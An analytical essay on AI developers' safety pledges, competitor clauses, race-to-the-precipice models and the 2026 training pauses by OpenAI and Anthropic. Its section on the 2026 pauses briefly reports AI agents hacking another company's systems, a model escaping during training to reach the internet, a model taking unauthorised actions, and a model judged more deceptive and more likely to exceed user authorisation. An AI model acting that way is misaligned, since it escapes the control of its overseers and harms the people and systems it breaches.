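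The promise could still lapse if it contained a condition that came true. Anthropic's promise contained such a condition, but the company rewrote the policy instead of invoking it. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen.

A promise also ends if its recipients release whoever made it. If pausing alone really would leave the public less safe, the public has good reason to release Anthropic, just as you would release a friend from a promise to drive you to a hospital that has closed. But the friend should ask you first, whereas Anthropic, which stood to gain billions of dollars by being released, decided the matter itself. A company can't easily ask the public, but it could consult a government or an independent panel, and it could give a year's notice.

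Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy and that people are right to hold it to account for having made the promise. These views are compatible. Walzer's political leader is right to order the torture and is still guilty of it, though Anthropic's case is much milder. Someone who rightly breaks a promise usually owes something to those who relied on it. Anthropic might owe them the extra commitments that Williams and Freund propose, and more effort to get a law passed. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's campaigning for regulation falls short of what its own reasoning requires. Johnson would agree, since he excuses people from cutting back alone only because he expects them to work for a rule that binds everyone.

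Some limits bind a company even if it never promised to keep them. If Anthropic believed that one of its models was likely to kill people, it would have a duty not to release it, even if a rival released an equally deadly one. The company has shown it can keep a limit its rivals reject. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that, in the week Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary was threatening to end its contracts because it restricted the military use of Claude, including in autonomous weapons. Rivals had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon. thezvi gives Anthropic credit for standing firm, and has more hope for a stand that a company takes now than for one it promises to take later.

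### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main rivals have also made their restraint depend partly on what others do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic used much the same reasoning a year later in version 3.0 of its policy.

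In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

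These conditions are stricter in one respect than those in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which didn't include a promise to stay safer than the careless rival. The announcement is also useful, because others can learn from it that a limit has moved. But the clause ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful company in the field. Suppose we could score safeguards out of ten, and three companies score 8 when a newcomer releases a similar system that scores 3. If all three have OpenAI's clause, each can drop to 4 and still be more protective than the newcomer. The only obstacle is the requirement not to increase the overall risk, which each company assesses for itself. Anthropic's "general upleveling" has the opposite effect, because it ties the company's standard to the best safeguard that a competitor has shown to be practical.

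OpenAI's clause may not survive the rewriting of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One of OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI feared that another model had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

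### Offers to slow down together

These clauses all explain when a developer may do less for safety, but in June 2026 Anthropic described a condition for doing more. It said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so too. This is close to the conditional pledge that the five boat owners could sign. Rivals could meet the condition, which counts in favour of the statement's sincerity. But "expect" is weaker than a promise, and "verifiably" assumes that someone can check. Checking is harder here than counting fishing boats in a harbour, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is training a stronger model in a data centre it already uses for other work.

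OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing one. It argues that common standards would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones. It proposes to measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and has published its own results. This would give developers the common unit they need to make matching pledges. OpenAI also paused work on its strongest models in September, without waiting for such an agreement.

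InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry that month to slow down together, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI supported the idea. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's view that rivals would rather race, though companies can voice support without slowing down, and he may have had other companies in mind. Lawyers have warned that the largest developers could break American competition law by agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei has asked the government to consider an exemption, but OpenAI's head of policy thinks the developers don't need one.

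## What a lone delay achieves in the AI race

By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had endorsed the idea of slowing down together, but every delay that year was a single company's decision. OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Whether such a delay makes anyone safer depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Philosophers had modelled this problem before either company existed.

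### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

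A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included, and that all the teams have chosen the same s. One of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

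s = µ/(e × n),

or at total safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 50%, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the risk falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams know both capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts back on safety when it knows the other is close behind.

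### One careful team

These results describe the point at which no team wants to change its precautions. The same assumptions show what happens if one of two teams is more careful than that. Let b be the rival's safety and b + d the careful team's. The careful team then wins with probability

p = (µ − d)²/(2µ²),

and the chance of a disaster is 1 − b − (p × d). Since p × d is never negative, the careful team never makes a disaster more likely than it would have been if both teams had been as careless as the rival.

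A team can still be too careful. The product p × d is largest when d is a third of µ. Beyond that, further precautions do more harm by letting the rival win more often than they do good by making the team's own victories safer. Once d reaches µ, the careful team never wins and its caution is futile. It takes less caution to reach this point when µ is small, meaning that cutting corners matters more than skill.

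The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1.

| Careful team's safety | Rival stays at 50% | Rival sees this and adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 46% | 42% |
| 83% | 43% | 24% |
| 100% | 44% | 12% |

In the right-hand column, the rival learns how careful the first team is and then chooses the level of safety that is best for itself. It becomes more careful, because it can beat a slower opponent without cutting as many corners, and a disaster would hurt it too. Against a perfectly safe opponent, it raises its own safety from 50% to 82%.

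Even the careful team benefits from total safety. It wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, while its rival's rises to 0.54. In most laboratory experiments on setting an example, the leaders did worse than this because their followers did not face a disaster of their own.

This hopeful result holds only if the rival can see the precautions, trusts that they will last, and believes in the danger. A rival that thinks its own AI is perfectly safe will just take the lead.

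### Getting caught and falling behind

In evolutionary models, teams copy whichever strategies have done well instead of calculating the best reply. These models show whether careful strategies survive. In *To regulate or not* (2019), being careful directly reduces a developer's payoff and also slows its progress. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same kind of race. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but if the careless one is found out, the careful one takes the whole market.

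Suppose the market is worth 100 in each round, precautions cost 10, and a careless developer is three times as fast as a careful one. If nobody catches the careless developer, it earns 75 and the careful one earns 15. Leaving aside any prize for finishing first, they earn the same only if the careless developer is found out 40% of the time. So a lone careful developer can survive if customers or regulators often discover who has been careless. But in *To regulate or not*, the risk of a disaster falls only on the developer that ignored safety. In the AI race, it also falls on careful developers and everyone else, which weakens the careless developer's reason to stop.

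In a later model, from 2022, The Anh Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to sign a safety commitment, with penalties for those who signed and then broke it. This led to good outcomes across the short races they examined, including some where punishing all risky work would have held back useful innovation. The result supports voluntary pledges that somebody enforces, but few AI companies have made pledges of that kind.

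In the July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the session. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain who chose it. Early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind also mattered. If companies behave the same way, a leader that slows down may reduce its rivals' fear of falling behind, while a company already behind will find it harder to slow down. But the competitive pressure was the same in every session, so the experiment didn't test whether easing it makes people more careful.

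In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They find that the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. The second finding seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found it safer for rivals not to know each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because the race Armstrong and colleagues studied is over in one step, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts a competitor to take more risk. In a race that goes on for years, each firm also needs to see that the other isn't secretly speeding up.

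### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions the fear about the hacking ability of another model, Astra, which was then unreleased. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces that pause to two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

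On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped during training through a flaw in the network's settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In the same period it decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents both decisions as part of a policy of pacing its models, and says that its new safety requirements slow releases.

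A company that can't keep its models off the internet has good reasons of its own to stop and fix the problem, whatever its rivals do. So these pauses reveal little about how much OpenAI would give up for the public's sake.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive had already made the case for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

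In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for others. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

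The company used the delay to work on safety and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It was also setting up new computing systems that would make its models harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

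Rivals did not wait for one another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, could hold back its top models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released two new ones on 9 November. The pause did not keep others off the market, but there is little evidence here that it made them hurry, since a model released two days into a rival's pause was finished before the pause began.

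### Six weeks or three days

If rivals carry on as before, a leading developer that stops all work can postpone the first dangerous model by at most the length of its pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. With a twelve-week lead, a six-week pause postpones the model by at most six weeks, and a year-long pause by at most twelve. A developer in second place can't postpone it by pausing, because the leader would still get there first.

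WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. By the same rule, a delay by all American developers could postpone the danger by no more than a year if China carried on.

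The rule understates what a delay achieves when followers depend on the leader. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The effect is much smaller if only one American company stops, since Chinese companies can copy from the others.

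In another respect the rule is too generous to Anthropic, which did not stop all work. It delayed one training run while its researchers went on improving their methods. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that delaying the run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's own staff, rather than its rivals, recover most of the six weeks, so the loss isn't displacement.

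Lifland's estimates for waiting periods are larger. They are medians of wide ranges, and they assume the rule lasts throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
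| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A two-week wait applied to every new model can do more than a single six-week delay because it slows the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. But Anthropic has only promised to try such a wait, and the estimate is for a rule that stays in force.

The delay also looks small compared with the pace of the work. The non-profit METR spent some weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. At that rate, what used to take a year takes six months, so even a complete six-week stop would offset only about a quarter of the time saved.

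Lifland's figure of two to three days measures only postponement, but the delay was also meant to improve safety. In the race model, disaster depends on how safe the winner's AI is, and more than 100 extra people working on safety might make it safer even if it arrives on almost the same date. Anthropic could have moved those people without delaying anything, but engineers who are busy training a model can hardly also secure the systems it will run on.

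### A delay that outsiders cannot see

The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders didn't see the original date in November and won't see training begin in January, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has another gap because it exempts safety research. Somebody has to decide which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, and Amodei's essay doesn't commit anyone to checking.

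Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic did delay something. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, published on 26 October, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. This warning matters to whether the delay was fair to shareholders, because people who bought shares in November had notice that directors might give up some of their profits.

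A rival may not accept evidence that would satisfy an investor. In the race model, the other team becomes more careful only if it can see the first team's caution and rely on it. Soviet scientists didn't believe that President Nixon had given up biological weapons, even though he had. Amodei proposes outside evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. He called them the key to making any promise about pace verifiable, and Anthropic committed to them in September without waiting for others.

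This is probably the best answer available, but it is incomplete. thezvi complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect their trade secrets. METR has studied Anthropic from the inside, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator could confirm a training run's start date without publishing any secrets, which would remove much of the doubt about January.

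### An alarm or a gift

If a lone delay gains only days, the best reason for it may be its effect on others. A company that holds back a product worth billions might convince governments that the danger is real, and governments can stop everyone. The AI Futures Project goes further than Anthropic and favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, which would help to secure an international agreement. He would have American development resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

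Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Only the first reason concerns rivals, so thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, his disagreement with Lifland is mainly about what China would do; otherwise, no change in rivals' behaviour could settle it.

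The alarm argument is stronger than it first appears. If a joint slowdown would postpone the danger by one year, an action that makes such a slowdown one percentage point more likely postpones it by 3.65 days on average, which is more than Lifland's estimate for the direct effect of Anthropic's delay. But if Anthropic lost so much influence by delaying that a joint slowdown became one percentage point less likely, the delay would do more harm than good.

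It is less clear how strong a warning Anthropic's November delay gave. Anthropic said that no particular danger had prompted it, which may be prudent but gives a sceptical official no new reason for alarm. OpenAI, by contrast, gave specific reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In laboratory experiments, people followed a leader's example most readily when they thought she knew something they didn't, and less readily when she gave up nothing by setting it. Amodei speaks of costly delays, but Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't expect it to ruin the company.

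Governments had already received a stronger warning in September, after the break-ins, the first pauses and Amodei's first essay. Amodei's rivals backed the essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins," and China responded that the proposal came from a Cold War playbook.

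Both governments did move a little. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and several developers, including Anthropic, signed an accord with Trump in which they agreed to police themselves. Little of this was due to the pauses, since the break-ins would have worried officials even if every company had kept training.

The promise about evaluators is a clearer case of a rival following. Amodei calls this kind of influence a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this influence works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, which is a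 bad trade if even the industry's best practices fall far short of what is needed.

Anthropic's experience supports the view that a lone pause helps rivals. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet by November Anthropic was able to raise $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. This suggests that a leading developer can give up a few months and survive. It doesn't show that one could survive a pause of several years, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

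### Asking for the means to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asks the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to control the pace of automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatures and stresses that the statement asks for the means to carry out a slowdown later, not for a slowdown now.

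The signatories could support this without wanting their own employer to stop alone, just as an owner on the lake can sign a pledge that binds her only if the others sign. The statement also bears on Karnofsky's doubt that every rival would prefer a joint pause to a race. Many employees of the competing companies evidently want at least the option of stopping, though they don't make the decisions. The signatures provide no evidence about companies whose staff didn't sign.

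Their managers have moved in the same direction. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting in September, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes setting the pace through both collective action by developers and government measures that change developers' incentives and make monitoring easier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

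The AI Futures Project has suggested two such tools. A government could require developers to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Or it could let them use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance. The first rule is easier to verify because inspectors can measure computing power. It would also let developers keep earning money from their existing models.
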